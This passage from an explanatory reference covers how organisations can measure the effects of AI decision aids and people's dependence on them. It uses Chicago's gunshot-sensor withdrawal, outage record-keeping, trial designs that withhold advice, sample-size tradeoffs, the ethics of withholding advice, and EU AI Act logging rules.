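The timing of a withdrawal is rarely random either. The Washington Times (2024) reports that Chicago's inspector general had found in 2021 that alerts "rarely produce evidence of a gun-related crime", and that Mayor Brandon Johnson called the sensors "walkie-talkies on a stick". Places that withdraw a system are likely to be those where it worked worst or had the least political support, so their results may not apply to places that keep it. Officials who withdraw a system after a bad year will also tend to see an improvement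 whatever they do, because of regression to the mean. And a new mayor who ends one programme usually starts others, which makes it hard to tell which change had an effect.

Researchers may be able to study a second introduction of gunshot detection in Chicago. The city's voters backed its return in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. Lum (2026), in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, reports that the council then gave the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay. If sensors return and responses to other calls slow again in the same areas, falling crime could no longer explain the pattern. But a different company's detector might send far fewer alerts, in which case even an exact repeat of the first rollout would not test the same system.

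## How to plan a deployment so that interruptions yield evidence

Chicago switched off its gunshot sensors without leaving any on for comparison, so researchers can't tell how much of the later change in response times came from the withdrawal. An organisation can avoid this problem by planning for interruptions before it starts using a system. This mostly means keeping better records and deciding in advance how to use them.

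### What to record

| Record for each case | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Time the case arrived | Staff may put off hard cases until the system is back |
| The system's output, even if nobody sees it, and the version that produced it | Shows what the system would have advised |
| Whether the person opened the output before deciding | Shows whether people who had advice actually looked at it |
| The final decision and who made it | Lets researchers compare the same person with and without advice |
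| The fallback used | People may have switched to another AI |
| Cases waiting and staff on duty | Helps separate the loss of advice from a rush |
| What happened later | Measures decision quality |

Wang and Baiocchi use the term "silent deployment" for running a system on a case and storing its advice without showing it to the decision-maker. These cases are valuable because their records include both the advice and a decision made without it.

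During a real outage the system produces no output to store, but the office can save the information the system would have used and run the same version on it later. It must save that information as it stood when the person decided, since case files change. In Allegheny County, the scores researchers recalculated were an imperfect standard partly because the files had changed. The office should also check that its supplier will keep the old version available.

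Staff can record what they used in place of the AI during an outage by choosing from a short list: a colleague, a written rule, another AI, or nothing. If the office bans other AI tools, it should promise not to punish people who admit to using one. Otherwise, most of those people will choose "nothing".

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before it gives its advice. The office needs only the final output to compare decisions with and without the agent, but it needs a much more detailed log to find out which step caused a mistake. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) tests ways to identify that step on a simulated chain of four steps. The method used in earlier work changes one step and reruns the later ones with new random choices. In this chain, it gives a step that cannot affect the result exactly the same score as the decisive one. Keeping the original random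 choices fixes that, but the decisive step then scores zero in about one run in ten. Mahale therefore recommends logging those random choices so that a reader can tell what a zero means.

### What to decide in advance

The office should define an outage using its own tests of the service, because the provider's status page may be updated late and partial outages affect only some customers. For example, it could send a test request every minute, and count an outage as starting when five in a row fail and ending when ten in a row succeed. It should count periods of bad answers separately.

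The comparison period could be the same hours on the previous three weeks' matching weekday, skipping any day with its own outage.

The office also needs to choose one main outcome and decide how to weigh one kind of mistake against another in it. If it tests seven unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, it has a 30% chance of finding at least one "effect" by luck. It can still report the other outcomes, but it should tell readers that they were not the main test.

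Rules for excluding cases should use only facts known when a case arrived, such as the type of claim. Excluding cases based on facts the system may have changed, such as how long the decision took, can skew the comparison, as the exclusion rule did in Liu and colleagues' first fractions experiment. The office can drop outages in which its main database also failed, but should do so before looking at the error rates.

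All of this belongs in a dated document, ideally held by someone outside the team that runs the system.

### Four ways to get a comparison

| | What it reveals | Cost | Risk to people affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for outages | The outage effect, including surprise and backlog | Low, mostly record-keeping | None added by the study |
| Staged introduction | The benefit of adoption, until the last group gets the system | Later groups wait | They miss a useful system, or avoid a harmful one |
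| Randomly withholding advice | The outage effect for single cases, without surprise or backlog | Software changes and checking | Some people's cases go without advice |
| Planned periods without the system | How staff cope over hours or days | Slower work, perhaps extra staff | Everyone in the period is affected at once |

Of these methods, only waiting for outages shows how people react to an unexpected failure. But the office can't choose when outages happen, and it would probably need many of them.

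A staged introduction works best if the office randomizes the order in which groups get the system. A staged introduction is also the only chance to observe people who have never had the system, so without one the office will find it hard to measure dependence on it later.

Planned outages can test whether staff can still do the whole job without the AI. The office should draw the dates at random, or managers will choose quiet days. If it announces them too early, staff can move hard cases out of the way, but if it gives no warning, it adds the surprise of a real failure. Telling staff on the morning of the outage is a reasonable compromise. Each outage counts as roughly one observation, so a dozen planned days a year can reveal only large effects.

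The designs can be combined. Staged introduction measures the benefit of adoption, and randomly withholding the system later measures the effect of an outage. Subtracting the first from the second gives an estimate of dependence, provided both estimates come from people who have used the system for a similar length of time.

### Why effects need tracking over time

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that together show how people change as they use a system. In the insurance office imagined earlier, staff got 20% of claims wrong if they had never had the tool, 12% while using it, and 25% after losing it. Suppose also that staff get 16% wrong on their first day with it, and that claims do not change. The effects, in percentage points, are then:

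| Effect | Comparison | Change in errors |
|---|---|---:|
| Immediate | First use, compared with never having it | −4 |
| Habituation | Long use, compared with first use | −4 |
| Global | Long use, compared with never having it | −8 |
| Skilling | Just lost it after long use, compared with never having it | +5 |

The global effect is the sum of the first two effects and corresponds to the benefit of adoption. In this reference, "dependence" means the skilling effect.

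An office that measures only the global effect can miss a problem it could fix. If a tool harms decisions at first but helps later, staff need practice before they use it on real cases. If it helps at first but less each month, staff may be copying its output without thinking or may have stopped paying attention to it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews to find out which, because both explanations fit the same data.

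A change over time can also come from harder claims or more experienced staff rather than from habit. To separate these causes, the office needs some people to start using the tool late, because they face the same claims as everyone else that month but are not yet used to the tool.

### Randomising by case or by person

A worker who sees advice in a random half of cases builds up only about half the habits of someone who always sees it. A trial that randomises by case can therefore misestimate what would happen if everyone always had the tool.

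Wang and Baiocchi work out the size of this error for a simple model in which people agree with a tool more often the more they use it. After a long trial, the estimated global effect on the share of correct decisions is off by

error = −(1 − p)(2a − 1)b

where p is the share of cases with advice, a is how often the tool is right, and b is how much long use raises the chance of agreeing with it. Take a tool that is right 80% of the time, and suppose that long use makes staff 20 points more likely to agree with it. If half the cases have advice, the trial understates the tool's benefit by 6 points. If 95% have it, the error is only 0.6 points.

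The formula assumes that using the tool does not change how well people decide without it. If staff have become dependent on it, withholding 5% of advice measures the effect of an outage rather than the benefit of adopting the tool.

Randomising by person avoids mixing these up. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the tool throughout, giving some people no access, and having the rest start or stop at different times. With five periods, that makes ten schedules. The office can store each person's schedule under their staff number so that the software switches the advice on and off automatically.

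But randomising by person takes a lot of people, because some are better at the job than others. In simulations of the same model, if long use raised agreement by 20 points, randomising by person estimated the global effect more accurately than a half-and-half split by case only with about 175 or more decision-makers. If long use raised agreement by 5 points, it took about 3,700, which only a large organisation has. A smaller one may still choose to randomise by person, because randomising by case can't separate the four effects without further assumptions.

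Colleagues also talk to each other and compete for the same resources. If one worker's tool recommends many home visits, fewer visits are left for another worker's cases. Where this matters, the office should randomise whole teams or sites, though this leaves even fewer units to compare.

### A benefits office that withholds 5% of its advice

A hypothetical office uses AI to check whether applications for housing support include the right documents. The tool recommends passing an application on or asking for more documents. A mistake usually delays the applicant by a few days, and staff can correct it. The office handles 400 of these applications a week and has 40 caseworkers, too few to randomise by person.

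The software draws a random number when each application arrives and hides the advice for 5% of applications, or 20 a week, but still stores it. The caseworker sees a note that no advice is available for this case, so nobody mistakes the missing advice for a fault. Applicants who apply again keep their first assignment.

Caseworkers can ask for the hidden advice if a case worries them, but the office still counts that case in the group whose advice was withheld. Otherwise the most difficult cases would drop out of the comparison.

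To measure errors, experienced staff recheck the applications without knowing what the tool advised or whether the caseworker saw that advice. They recheck both approvals and refusals, which avoids the selective labels problem.

Suppose that caseworkers get 10% of applications wrong with advice, and the office wants to be able to detect a rise to 13% without it. The usual sample-size calculation, adjusted for unequal groups, gives these numbers:

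| | Withheld | With advice, checked again | Time needed | Extra mistakes if the rise is real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% withheld, check everything | 1,030 | 19,500 | 51 weeks | 31 |
| 5% withheld, check four with advice for each one without | 1,180 | 4,730 | 59 weeks | 35 |
| Half withheld, check everything | 1,770 | 1,770 | 9 weeks | 53 |

The middle option seems best for this office. It takes eight weeks longer than checking everything, but saves more than 14,000 checks. Withholding half would give an answer much sooner but cause more mistakes, and staff would probably resist it, as METR's developers did. If caseworkers ask for the advice in a tenth of the withheld cases, the office needs about a quarter more cases.

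Each withheld case provides more evidence than a case affected by an outage. If a typical outage covered 50 applications and cases within an outage were only slightly alike (ρ = 0.05), the office would need at least 70 outages to match the evidence from 1,030 withheld cases.

The office can also use the stored advice to measure how often the tool alone would have been right on the applications that caseworkers judged without it. If the tool was right more often than they were, the office might consider automating some checks.

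The office would learn less about change over time, because it would withhold advice in only about 260 cases a quarter, too few to detect a rise smaller than six or seven points. It also couldn't tell how staff would cope with losing the tool for all 400 applications in a week, because it would be withholding advice in individual cases while everything else ran normally. A few planned days without the tool would help it find out.

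### When withholding advice is wrong

Withholding the AI's advice from some users is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the advice helps. Giving everyone an untested system is also risky, and it leaves no comparison group for detecting any harm.

It is wrong to withhold advice that very probably prevents serious or irreversible harm. A hospital shouldn't hide a reliable warning about a dangerous drug combination to find out how many doctors would have missed it. It can learn from accidental outages instead, or test two ways of displaying the warning.

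An organisation should also ask what its staff will use when the tool is unavailable. In the Colorado child protection trial, teams without a score used the same records and meetings as before. An office that has cut staff since adopting a tool can't match its old standard of service without it, so withholding the tool may leave people worse off than if the office had never had it.

Offices may misjudge which cases are low-stakes. A three-day delay is minor for most applicants but not for someone about to be evicted. The benefits office should therefore leave urgent applications out of the trial. It should also check that the remaining cases do not come mainly from one group, which would bear most of the risk.

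If cases handled without the AI start to go badly during a trial, someone independent should be able to stop it under a rule written beforehand. That rule needs to be stricter than the usual 5% test, because an office that checks its results every week will eventually see an alarming difference by chance.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has logging and monitoring rules for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, and AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, from deployers, such as a benefits office, who use it.

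The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026), Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must also monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse performance data, which deployers may supply.

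Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It did not postpone Article 72, which is in a different chapter. But Article 72 concerns compliance with requirements that are postponed, so it can have little practical effect before those dates.

Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that already has its tool might therefore not have to start keeping these logs for more than three years.

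The document checker in the example may also be exempt from the rules entirely, because the Act excludes some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that each organisation must decide for itself whether a particular use is high-risk.

Even where the duties apply, they would capture only part of the list above:

| Record | Covered by the Act? |
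|---|---|
| Output shown to staff | Probably, in the system's logs |
| Output hidden from staff | Not specifically |
| Final decision | Not specifically |
| Who made the decision | Only who verified a match, for remote biometric identification |
| Whether staff opened the output | Not specifically |
| Fallback and workload | No |
| Later outcomes | Perhaps, as part of the provider's monitoring |

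Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets out what logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation, but lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough where people and AI work together. It proposes recording who owned the final decision and when control passed between person and system. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* likewise includes a field for human overrides.

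Neither proposal solves the main problem in studying outages, which is that an AI system can't log what people do while it is down. The office's own case-management software has to record that.

Six months is also too short to observe many outcomes. The Virginia sentencing study followed people for three years, and Allegheny's score predicted placements over two years. The Act sets six months as a minimum, so an office can keep its records longer if data protection law allows.

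Article 72 requires providers to monitor whether a system continues to meet the Act's requirements. A provider could comply without testing whether people decide better with the system than without it. The Commission must publish a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and it could use the template to ask for records of interruptions and fallbacks.

Two parts of the law may still help researchers. The duty to suspend a risky system will create withdrawals to study, though any later improvement may be partly due to regression to the mean. The 2026 regulation also lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An office could use that data to check whether errors rise more for some groups than for others when its system goes down.
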